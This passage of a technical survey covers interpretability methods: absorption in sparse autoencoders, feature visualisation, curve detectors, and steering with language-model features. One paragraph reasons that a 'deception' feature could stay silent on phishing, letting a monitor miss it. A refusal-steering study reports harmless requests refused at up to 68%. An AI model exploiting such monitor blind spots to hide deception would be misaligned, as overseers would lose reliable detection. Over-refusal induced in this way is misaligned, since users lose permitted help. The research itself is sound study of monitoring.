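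| Method | Absorption in the standard SAE | Absorption with the remedy | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka (Bussmann and colleagues) | 0.49 | 0.05 | Variance explained falls from 72% to 70%; about 50% more training time |
| OrtSAE (*C²R*) | 0.20 | 0.06 | None on interpretability or prediction quality |
| C²R, medium penalty | 0.20 | 0.06 | None on interpretability or prediction quality |
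| C²R, strongest penalty | 0.20 | 0.04 | Prediction quality falls from 0.960 to 0.952; interpretability from 0.920 to 0.917 |

"Prediction quality" measures how well the SAE's reconstruction preserves the language model's predictions when it replaces the real activations. The Matryoshka figures come from different SAEs, so they are not directly comparable with the rest. No method in the table eliminates absorption.

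Nearly all of this evidence comes from first-letter tests. *Tree SAE* (2026), which builds a hierarchy into the SAE, uses the same test. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does too, and its SAEs had less absorption than a standard type. A method could do well on spelling and still learn features for other concepts that stay silent when they should fire.

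### Absorption beyond spelling

The mechanism requires only that one concept implies another, so it should also affect features that track meaning rather than spelling. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and girls' names, including "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not fire on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a "Lily" feature and a general feature that still fired on "Lily". *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has since extended the first-letter test to families of related concepts in GPT-2.

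None of these experiments measured absorption in a safety-relevant concept, but it is reasonable to infer that the same thing could happen to a feature labelled "deception". Phishing emails are deceptive, but if an SAE has a separate phishing feature, its deception feature might stay off on them, and a monitor that checks only the deception feature would miss them. Testing this would require texts labelled for deception, including many specific kinds, and a probe good enough to serve as a comparison, both of which are much harder to get for deception than for the letter S.

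## Artificial images that maximise a feature in an image classifier

The top-activating examples for BERT's neurons changed with the dataset. With image models, researchers can avoid searching a dataset by using activation maximisation to generate an artificial image that strongly activates a feature, called a feature visualisation. Because the image can contain anything, it could show what the feature detects more precisely than any photograph. But it could look nothing like the images the model normally sees, so a label based on it may not hold for photographs.

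### How to construct the image

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method and named it. They had considered collecting the real images that activate a neuron most, but it was unclear how many to keep or which part of each image mattered. They turned the search into an optimisation problem instead. If h(x) is the neuron's activation on an image x, the goal is to find

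x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

The maximising image is the one with the highest activation among all images of length ρ, where an image's length is the norm of its vector of pixel values. Without such a limit, increasing the pixel values could often raise the activation indefinitely.

Gradient ascent finds an approximate answer. It starts from random pixels and repeats four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record the neuron's activation.
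2. Compute the gradient ∂h/∂x, which gives the effect on the activation of a small change to each pixel.
3. Move all the pixels a small distance η along the gradient: x ← x + η ∂h/∂x.
4. Rescale the image to length ρ.

The process stops when the activation no longer rises much. Unlike training, it changes the image and leaves the network's weights fixed. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses the same update rule.

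The method works perfectly for a neuron in the first layer whose activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, h(x) = w · x. The gradient is w everywhere, so the ascent ends at x* = ρw/‖w‖. This image is proportional to the neuron's weights, so it shows how the neuron ranks every possible input. In deeper layers the gradient differs from image to image, and the ascent can stop at a local maximum, where no small change to the image raises the activation even though a different image would give a higher one.

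This mostly didn't cause the trouble that Erhan and colleagues expected. They used small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12-pixel patches of photographs, and tried nine random starting images per neuron. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, and each pattern activated its own neuron much more than it activated most other neurons. They suggested that such a pattern could be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing".

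### Noise and regularisers

In larger networks, plain gradient ascent produces images that look like noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found in *Feature Visualization* that some of what a neuron really detects tends to appear eventually, but patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next dominate the image. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer.

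Nobody fully understands why the patterns form. They seem to come partly from the way image networks shrink the image as it passes through the layers, by skipping positions or merging neighbouring values. When the gradient travels back through these steps, some pixels get a larger share of it than their neighbours, which creates a checkerboard pattern. Training on photographs also does little to control how a network responds to noise.

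To get recognisable pictures, researchers add a regulariser, which is a penalty or constraint that favours more natural images. *Feature Visualization* describes three families:

- **Frequency penalties** discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. They remove noise, but also weaken real edges.
- **Random transformations** shift, rotate or resize the image slightly before each step. A pattern that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place stops working, so the ascent favours sturdier ones.
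- **Learned priors** restrict the search to images that a separate generative model considers realistic. These give the most lifelike pictures, but it is hard to tell which details come from the classifier and which from the generative model.

Olah and his co-authors also described each image as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels, and scaled the waves so that fine ones did not grow faster than coarse ones. This changes which local maximum the ascent tends to reach, without ruling out any image. For most of their pictures, they combined this method with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes in size of up to 5%.

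The regulariser therefore strongly affects what a visualisation looks like. If it is weak, the picture may have little to do with normal use, but as it gets stronger, the picture starts to resemble a dataset example and has the same problem with misleading correlations. For example, if the photographs that activate a neuron all show dogs on grass, it is unclear whether the neuron detects dogs or grass. Gradient ascent should add grass only if grass raises the activation, but a generative model trained on similar photographs might add it anyway.

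A single picture can also suggest too narrow a label. In *Feature Visualization*, the image optimised for one neuron looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. The researchers then optimised several images at once to activate the neuron while differing from one another. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron mostly responded to fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one that activated the neuron showed a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour.

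### Predicting responses to photographs

If a visualisation shows what a feature detects, it should help people predict which photographs activate the feature. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images that activated a feature very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs they thought activated the feature more. The reference images were either visualisations made with the 2017 method or photographs from ImageNet, InceptionV1's training set.

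| Reference images | Participants | Correct with visualisations | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| One strong, second experiment | 23 | about 65% | 73% |

Guessing would give 50%, and participants with no reference images did little better than that. Visualisations therefore help people predict how features respond to photographs, but other photographs help more. In the first experiment, participants were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. People who already knew about image networks did no better than those who didn't, and features that Olah and his co-authors had picked as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

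These scores are probably higher than they would be in normal use. Borowski and colleagues designed the task to get the best possible performance, and each pair of test photographs included one with very high activation and one with very low activation. Telling apart two photographs with similar activations would be harder.

The comparison may also favour photographs, since the reference and test photographs came from the same dataset and the same extremes of activation. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how networks respond to natural images, so this is the comparison that matters. That is reasonable for ImageNet photographs. But the main advantage of artificial images is that they don't depend on a dataset, and the experiment did not test whether they are more useful when the test photographs come from a different dataset.

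### Does the network process visualisations like photographs?

One possible reason visualisations were less helpful is that they activate a feature through different earlier neurons than real images do. For example, a picture could strongly activate a classifier's "cat" neuron without activating the earlier neurons for paws and whiskers that real cats activate. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues designed a sanity check for this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024).

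The researchers visualised neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Each one represents a single class, so its correct label is known. They chose ten classes at random, made ten visualisations of each, and compared them with photographs that the network classified correctly. At each layer, they measured the similarity of two images using Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when the same neurons are relatively active for both.

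They compared the visualisations with photographs of the same class, and also compared photographs with one another, both within a class and between classes. If the average correlations at a layer are r_vis, r_same and r_diff respectively, the layer's score is

score = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

A score of 1 means the visualisations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another. A score of 0 means the visualisations resemble those photographs only as much as photographs of other classes do. For example, if r_same is 0.50, r_diff is 0.30 and r_vis is 0.32, the score is 0.1.

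The scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that photographs of a class were about as similar to pictures of unrelated things as to the visualisation of their own class. The scores rose in the last third, which is unsurprising because the optimisation target is in the last layer. Two other measures of similarity gave the same overall result.

Some of this difference may be harmless. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, and a picture of a cat can be useful without having the same textures as a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but the scores stayed low in later layers, which respond to parts of objects. In those layers, the network should respond to a good picture of a cat much as it does to a photograph of one.

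Another possibility is that any unusual image would get a low score. The researchers tested this with ImageNet-V2, which contains new photographs of the ImageNet classes, and NINCO, which contains only objects outside those classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class were much more similar to one another than the visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result, although the visualisations might be much stranger than NINCO photographs. That would explain the failure, but it wouldn't make the visualisations any more reliable for choosing a label that is supposed to apply to photographs.

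The check covered only one network and its final layer. A neuron in an early layer depends on far fewer processing steps, so there are fewer ways for its visualisation to activate it unusually. A visualisation could also pass the check and still be misleading. Suppose a neuron detects grass, but its visualisation shows a realistic cow standing on grass. The picture would pass because the network would process it much like a photograph of a cow, but "cow" would be the wrong label for the neuron.

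Visualisations can also be made misleading on purpose. Geirhos and colleagues changed what a network's visualisations showed while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

### Newer visualisation methods

Geirhos and colleagues recommended running the sanity check on every new visualisation method, but published results of the check on newer methods are hard to find. Some researchers still use the 2017 method. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies it to directions that represent concepts such as "cat" and "boat", and treats exaggerated cat or boat features in the pictures as a sign that the directions are at least partly right, though it notes that the pictures can be hard to interpret.

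Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, adjust an image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of real reference images, instead of maximising one activation. For a class, the reference images are random photographs of that class. For a neuron inside the network, they are the patches of training images that activate the neuron most, and the method gives more weight to activations that contribute to the neuron's response. This should keep grass out of a picture of a dog's ear, even if most of the dogs were photographed on grass.

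The researchers tested whether ResNet50, the classifier they were visualising, could recognise the intended class in each picture. They also tested CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text.

| Method | ResNet50 recognises the class | CLIP recognises the class |
|---|---|---|
| The 2017 method | 21% | 7% |
| MACO, which fixes the strength of each frequency to that of a typical image | 29% | 13% |
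| DeepInversion, which also uses statistics of the network's activations | 100% | 30% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% |
| Real photographs | – | 69% |

The 21% is surprising because the method had optimised each picture for the class that ResNet50 then failed to recognise. Görgün and colleagues think the older methods also add irrelevant details, which point the classifier towards other classes. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's pictures were also the easiest to interpret.

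The main paper does not report the sanity check. VITAL would probably do well on it, because the method explicitly makes its pictures resemble photographs in intermediate layers. But that would also make a high score weaker evidence that the picture shows what the neuron detects. VITAL also brings back the dependence on a dataset. If the reference images cover only some of the things that activate a neuron, the picture will probably leave out the rest, much as a label from one corpus did for the BERT neurons.

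### What the highest and lowest activations leave open

Even a perfect visualisation shows only how a feature responds to one image. Geirhos and colleagues proved that knowing this response guarantees very little about how the feature responds to other images. They treat a feature as a function f that takes an image and returns an activation between 0 and 1. Someone is given the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values, and uses them to predict f(x) for a new image x.

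A guess halfway between the lowest and highest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem is that no strategy can guarantee a smaller error. For any feature and any strategy, there is a feature with the same extremes for which the strategy is wrong by at least half the range on some image. This remains true if the person knows that f is a neural network, that it is made of straight pieces, or that it only rises. A second theorem shows that knowing the extremes does not even guarantee a correct answer about whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

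As a simple example, suppose the input x is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how complete a curve is in an image, from no curve to a perfect one. Two features, f and g, both rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. The graph of each consists of two straight line segments, which meet at (0.9, 0.05) for f and at (0.1, 0.95) for g.

| How complete the curve is (x) | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
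| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both features have the same visualisation, a perfect curve, so both would get the label "curve". But f barely responds to a curve that is 90% complete, while g responds almost fully to one that is 10% complete. A monitor that raises an alert above 0.5 would miss nearly all imperfect curves if it used f, and would raise alerts for barely formed curves if it used g. Any single prediction of the response at x = 0.5 must be wrong by at least 0.47 for one of the two features.

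The proof uses a more extreme pair of functions. One stays at the minimum until halfway between the two extreme inputs and then rises, while the other reaches the maximum by halfway and stays there. At the halfway point they differ by the full range, so any prediction there is wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

The extremes of a function are enough to determine it only if the function is very simple. If f is a straight line in a single variable, two points determine it. Knowing that f changes slowly can also help. Showing more examples does not solve the problem, because two functions can share their ten highest peaks and still behave very differently near them. Labels based on top-activating examples from a dataset therefore have the same problem.

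However, the theorem is about the worst case. It does not show that training often produces features like f and g, and the people in Borowski and colleagues' experiment did much better than chance. A strategy can work for many real features and still fail for others with the same extremes, and someone looking at a visualisation cannot tell which kind of feature it belongs to. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how common the misleading kind is, though they point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn.

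They also found a hint that simpler features are easier to interpret. For 84 InceptionV1 features, they measured how much the gradient changed direction during the first steps of activation maximisation. People were better at predicting features whose gradient changed direction less (a correlation of −0.36). But the relationship weakened when the researchers included later steps, and another measure of simplicity showed no relationship.

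### Testing the label "curve"

Defenders of feature visualisation can reply that it is a way of forming hypotheses. *Feature Visualization* warned that the method would never give a complete understanding on its own, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for exploration but not for confirmation. Once a picture suggests a label, other experiments can test it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, ran such tests on ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, each of which seemed to detect curves at a different angle.

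Activation maximisation produced curves for these neurons every time, even when the researchers rewarded it for varied images. They warned that a neuron could still respond to something quite different at weaker activations, so they looked at how one of the neurons, 3b:379, responded to photographs. Many of the photographs that activated it most strongly showed clocks, which could have led to the label "clock". But when the researchers traced the activation back to the previous layer, they found that the neuron was responding to the clocks' curved edges.

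Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. He put them into four groups: curves at the right angle, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong angle, and images with no curve. The strongest activations came reliably from curves, while imperfect curves tended to produce weaker ones.

The results for weak activations were less clear. The neuron fired in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most images labelled as curves seemed to produce a weak activation or none. The researchers think labelling errors explain at least part of this large number of apparent misses. Images that barely activate the neuron are so common that a small share of them mislabelled as curves would outnumber the real curves.

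To reduce this problem, they weighted each image by the strength of its activation. Curves and imperfect curves then accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation. Much of the remaining 45% may also have come from curves, because tracing the activations revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Still, 55% is lower than the top examples alone would suggest.

The researchers then drew their own curves and varied the angle, curvature and colour. Some of these drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The activation fell as the angle moved away from the angle that activated the neuron most, but changed little with colour. Corners activated the neuron less than smooth curves did, and rounding the corners increased the activation. However, barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations,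 so the neuron is not a perfectly reliable curve detector.

The network's weights provide further evidence. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, showed that the neurons get most of their input from simpler line and curve detectors, and pass their output to later neurons that detect circles and spirals. The researchers also built a detector by setting its weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes this reconstruction in detail.

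The theorem weakens only one part of this case, the evidence from visualisation. *Zoom In* argues that visualisation establishes a causal link, because gradient ascent added everything in the picture to make the neuron fire more. That is good evidence about the picture, but the theorem shows that it guarantees nothing about ordinary images. The theorem does not weaken the evidence from photographs, drawings or weights, because they provide information beyond the two extremes. In the example above, a single measurement at x = 0.5 would distinguish f from g.

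Testing a finite set of images cannot rule out that some other kind of image also activates the neuron, and *Zoom In* accepts that rare exceptions are possible. The weights determine the neuron's response to every input, but the researchers did not understand the role of many of the smaller weights.

This kind of study is also slow. The researchers expected their work on the curve neurons to take a week, but it took months. Curves are also unusually easy to study, because a computer can draw them at any angle and size. *Zoom In* proposes testing a dog-head neuron with pictures of a 3D model from different angles, but notes that such tests take much more work for more abstract features.

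## Language-model features whose trigger and effect differ

The tests on the curve neurons mostly examined what makes a neuron fire. Studies of language models have also measured how features affect the output. A label that correctly describes what makes a feature fire can be a poor guide to its effect.

### Input and output scores

Arad and colleagues measured the two roles separately. In its last step, a language model multiplies the final activation vector by the unembedding matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. A higher logit makes the token more likely to come next. Arad and colleagues first applied this step directly to each feature's decoder vector. This method, known as the logit lens, gives a rough list of the tokens the feature promotes, and they kept the top 20.

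The input score compares this list with the tokens that make the feature fire. For each feature, they took between 20 and 100 sentences that activated it strongly and noted the token with the highest activation in each:

input score = share of these tokens that are on the feature's list

The output score measures whether raising the feature makes the model produce tokens from the list. The researchers gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steered strongly with the feature. They then looked for the listed token that ranked highest in the model's predictions. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

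P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

For a token near the top of the ranking, r/V is almost zero, so the score is roughly the increase in probability.

Two features of Gemma 2 show how far apart the scores can be:

| | "Primary" feature (layer 8) | "Hair" feature (layer 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Text after "She saw", moderate steering | "a teacher who was responsible for teaching her son" | "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess" |
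| Text after "She saw", very strong steering | "school", over and over | "hair", over and over |

The first feature fires on the word "primary", and variants of "primary" fill its list, so the label describes the trigger well. But strong steering made the model write "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Later layers probably use the feature to identify the current word, then predict what usually follows it. Someone who had seen only the label would probably have expected the model to write "primary".

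Features that score high on both measures can behave the same way. One has "contact" as its top token, and steering with it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. Arad and colleagues found that features with high input scores tended to produce words that often appear alongside their top token.

However, such features were rare. In a sample of 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, those in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Those in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in between had low scores on both.

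Selecting features by output score made steering work better. Removing features that scored below 0.01 discarded about 60% of them, and steering with the rest made the model write more of the listed tokens on average. That test is partly circular, because the output score is calculated from the same token lists. A better test is AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates steered text from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the intended concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows instructions. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

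The paper's main claim of a two- to threefold improvement compares these results with the lower SAE scores that AxBench reported, 0.191 and 0.140. Steering was still much less effective than prompting, which scored about 1.07. Filtering also doesn't improve any individual feature, so a concept whose only feature fails the test still has no usable feature for steering.

### Reading a feature from the model's weights

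Liu and Deng apply the same idea to both of a feature's vectors. A model has an embedding matrix W_E, which turns each input token into a vector, and an unembedding matrix W_U, which turns the final vector into logits. If e_i is the feature's encoder vector and d_i its decoder vector, they compute

input-token scores = e_i W_Eᵀ

output-token scores = norm(d_i) W_U

where "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step. The first line gives the tokens whose embeddings should make the feature fire. The second gives the tokens it should promote. Neither calculation requires running the model on any text.

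The researchers counted a feature as having a coherent token meaning if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that passed had "freezer", "refrigeration" and "frozen" among its top tokens. Based on the output-token scores, an average of 24.0% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B. These shares ranged from about 10% to 50% when the researchers made the cut-offs stricter or looser. Coherent features were most common near the beginning and end of the model, and this pattern varied less with the cut-offs.

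Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so scoring its features by input tokens and by output tokens gave similar results. Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices, and the results differed. With input-token scoring, many features were coherent in the first few layers and almost none were after the first third of the model. With output-token scoring, almost none were coherent at the start, but more than half were at the final layer. Many of Llama's early features recognise particular words, which someone who looked only at output tokens would miss.

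To check that the output-token scores predict a real effect, Liu and Deng ablated up to 100 coherent features in each of 16 layers and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. They compared each coherent feature with an incoherent one that had a decoder vector of similar length and fired at the same place. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for coherent features, depending on the layer, and at most 0.13 for incoherent features. The coherent feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs.

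This comparison favours the coherent features because it always used their own top token. Ablating them also changed the model's predictions more across the whole vocabulary, which is stronger evidence. But the researchers tested each coherent feature on the prompt that activated it most, and matched the comparison feature only on the length of its vector, so if the comparison feature was firing weakly, ablating it removed less from the model's activations.

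A feature without a coherent list of output tokens can still influence attention, the mechanism that moves information from one token's position to another, and a label based on output tokens would miss this role. Liu and Deng also used the weights to pick out features that should influence attention in the next layer. Ablating these features typically changed the relevant attention at least nine times as much as ablating matched ones did.

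The output-token calculation uses no inputs, so it avoids the dependence on dataset that affected the BERT neurons. But it also ignores everything that varies between prompts. It treats the decoder vector as if it went straight to the model's last step, although in a real run the later layers first combine it with information from the rest of the prompt. The "hair" feature therefore gets the same token list for a shampoo advert as for a court report, even if its effect differs between them. Ablation could reveal such differences, but in this study each feature was tested on only one prompt.

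### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether features with good labels are also useful, by checking whether SAEs with higher interpretability scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five types at six levels of sparsity for each of three language models. Using 100 features from each SAE, they scored interpretability with SAEBench's version of the detection score and steering with the AxBench ratings.

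They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. This statistic takes every possible pair of SAEs and asks whether the more interpretable one is also better at steering. If the answer is yes for C pairs and no for D pairs, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A τ of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 that they are unrelated. Wang and colleagues used a version that corrects for ties and found a τ of 0.298 across their 90 SAEs. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE was better at steering in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest (τ = 0.54) in the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 features active per token, and disappeared in those with about 500 or more.

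The researchers suspected that features with little effect on the output were hiding the relationship. They therefore selected features by how much raising them changed the probability of the model's most likely next token, whatever that token was. The average steering score rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, depending on the model. The new averages were 13% to 41% higher than when they selected features by output score. Some of the gain may come from trying several groups of features and keeping the best for each SAE. But after this selection τ fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero.

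The study ranks whole SAEs, so it can't show whether a well-labelled feature steers better than a badly labelled one in the same SAE. On that question, Arad and colleagues cite earlier work in which Paulo and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between the quality of features' activation-based labels and the features' causal role.

### Does the effect stay the same from prompt to prompt?

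A feature could also steer well on one prompt and badly on another. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, looked for such failures in Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs for all 32 layers. Some features did what their labels suggested. One labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and steering with it changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Others were less predictable:

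| Label (shortened) | Prompt | No steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | "My favorite sport is" | Baseball | Soccer at strength 1, tennis at strength 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | Margarita | Coffee at strength 5; hot tea, then coffee, at 6 and 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | Hummingbird | American robin at strengths 2, 5 and 10 |

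In another case, the trigger and the effect matched each other but not the label. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin". When the researchers steered against it on a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote about a casket instead of a coffin. The feature seems to represent the letters "coff". Two other features, in layers 6 and 19, had the same label but different triggers and effects.

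Surrounding words can also affect whether a feature fires. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not fire on "coffee" alone but did fire on "cup of poison".

Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and to have little effect in late ones. The weak effect in late layers seems to conflict with the high output scores that Arad and colleagues found there. But the two groups used different models and set the steering strength differently, and Ronge and colleagues relied on informal comparisons.

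The examples were also chosen to illustrate problems, so we can't tell from them how common the problems are. Some of the odd results could be due to chance. The published tennis example has only one continuation for each strength, and a small disturbance might change baseball to soccer regardless of what the feature means.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured the stability of effects for thousands of features in Gemma 2 2B. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, ablates the same feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active. Each time, it records the change in the logit of every token:

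Δ = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

Both runs use the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so reconstruction errors do not count as part of the feature's effect. Since ablation always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder vector, Δ can point in different directions only if the later layers respond differently.

The simplest test averages the cosine similarity between the effects over every pair of prompts. If the effect always points the same way, the average is 1. But a low average can have several causes. Suppose that removing a feature raises "Paris" and lowers "London" in two prompts, and does exactly the opposite in two others. Two of the six pairs have a similarity of 1 and four have −1, so the average is −1/3, even though the effect always lies along the same line. The method therefore also checks for a shared line, clusters of similar effects, and effects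 that are combinations of a few directions.

The researchers compared two groups of features. The first group helped to control which country the model associates with a city. They expected these to have fairly stable effects, because the facts do not depend on the prompt. The second group fired consistently on tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, applying a made-up rule or translating a word. These totals combine three types of SAE:

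| Effect across prompts | City and country features | Copying, rule and translation features |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1%) |
| A line with two opposite directions, or several clusters | 26 (0.2%) | 0 |
| A few directions | 2,032 (19%) | 3 (1%) |
| Spread over many directions | 2,589 (24%) | 74 (31%) |
| No pattern identified | 5,960 (56%) | 159 (67%) |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

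The table leaves out 8,750 city and country features that had a measurable effect in fewer than eight contexts. The second column counts a feature once for each task in which it was selected.

Hardly any feature in either group had the same effect on the logits in every prompt, even though the features mattered to the model's performance. In one SAE, ablating nine features together cut accuracy on a word-labelling task from 100% to 18%, while ablating nine random features with similar activity left it at 94% on average.

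A feature's label can be correct even when its effect on the logits changes between prompts. A copying feature should promote "apple" when the word to copy is "apple" and "car" when it is "car". The label "copies the earlier word" could be correct in every prompt, even though no fixed list of tokens describes the effect. This reasoning is less convincing for a feature labelled "France". Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing such a feature might favour "Japan" in one sentence and "Spanish" in another, depending on the wording.

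The results for city and country features are also hard to interpret because the group included 12,900 of the roughly 65,000 features in one SAE, and many of them may have little to do with countries. "No pattern identified" means only that a feature did not meet any of the method's thresholds. The experiment removed features at their natural strength in one layer of a small model. Steering, which adds a large multiple of a decoder vector, might have a more uniform effect.

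### A refusal feature with wider effects

A feature that reliably has the effect its label describes may also have other effects. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They noted which SAE features were active when the model refused to write a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. They then increased the activation of candidate features on 250 other prompts and chose the feature that increased refusals most consistently.

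In the main experiment, they held this feature at a fixed value of 10 or 12 while the model ran:

| | No steering | Held at 10 | Held at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (WildGuard) | 58% | 91% | 96% |
| Harmless requests refused (WildGuard) | 6% | 41% | 68% |
| Correct answers on general knowledge (MMLU) | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| Correct answers on maths word problems (GSM8K) | 83% | 70% | 36% |

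From the label "refusal", a reader could predict the first row and, with some thought, the second, but not the worse maths. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the model was answering incorrectly, not declining to answer. On the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, it became much more likely to choose option C.

The loss of ability could arise because the feature does more than its label suggests, or because pushing any feature this hard damages the model. To separate these explanations, the researchers steered with a feature that makes the model discuss Western philosophy. This did similar and sometimes greater damage, and one response credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The loss is therefore not specific to refusal. It is also unlikely to come from information that the SAE failed to reconstruct, because the researchers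 added that information back. They saw the same trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering raised refusals of harmful requests from 60% to 80% but lowered the MMLU score from 68% to 59%.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that "refusal" is the wrong label, but good evidence that a feature can be unsafe to amplify even if its label is correct. The researchers suggest steering only when a separate classifier is unsure whether a prompt is harmful, which would leave most ordinary prompts unaffected.

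### Labels based on the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed labeling features by their effects on the model's output. One of their methods gives a language model the tokens that the logit lens lists for a feature. Another increases the feature's activation while the model runs and lists the tokens whose scores rise most. These labels described the effects of steering better than labels based on activating examples. Combining the two kinds of label described both triggers and effects best. The output-based labels also helped the researchers find inputs that activated features previously thought never to fire.

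A label for the feature that fires on business text but pushes the output towards war could mention both the trigger and the effect. Someone building a monitor needs to know what text activates the feature, and someone steering the model needs to know how the feature changes the output.

The approach still has some of the problems above. Liu and Deng point out that it omits the input-token scores, which revealed the meaning of many early features in Llama. A list of promoted tokens also suits the "hair" feature much better than a copying feature, whose promoted tokens should change with the prompt. An effect measured on a single neutral prompt, as in the output score, or on a blank input may not hold in ordinary text. Repeating the measurement on varied prompts would show how much the promoted tokens change, but would require many more runs for each feature.

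## Image-generator features switched on with an empty prompt

A language-model feature's effect can change from prompt to prompt, so one way to see what a feature does by itself is to remove the prompt. Image generators suit this test because anyone can inspect the resulting picture. Surkov and colleagues switched on features in SDXL Turbo with an empty prompt, then compared the pictures with images that activate each feature in normal use. How well the two matched depended heavily on which part of the network the feature came from.

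### How the intervention works

SDXL Turbo turns random noise into an image that fits a text prompt, in one to four steps. Eleven of the model's blocks of layers take the prompt as input. Surkov and colleagues switched off each block in turn and picked the four that changed the image most. One mainly affects composition, such as the size and framing of objects. Another adds most of the style, meaning colours and textures, and a third adds local details. The fourth, in the middle of the network, had subtle effects that the researchers found hard to describe.

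In these blocks, the network represents the image as a grid of 16 × 16 positions, with a vector at each. The block adds an update to every vector, and the researchers trained SAEs on these updates. The SAEs used for the isolated images had 5,120 features, of which at most ten could be active at a position. If v is the vector entering the block, then in a normal run the vector leaving it is approximately

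v′ = v + Σ z_i d_i

where z_i is the activation of feature i and d_i is its decoder vector. In an empty-prompt intervention, the researchers discard the whole update and put one feature in its place:

v′ = v + γkμ_i d_i

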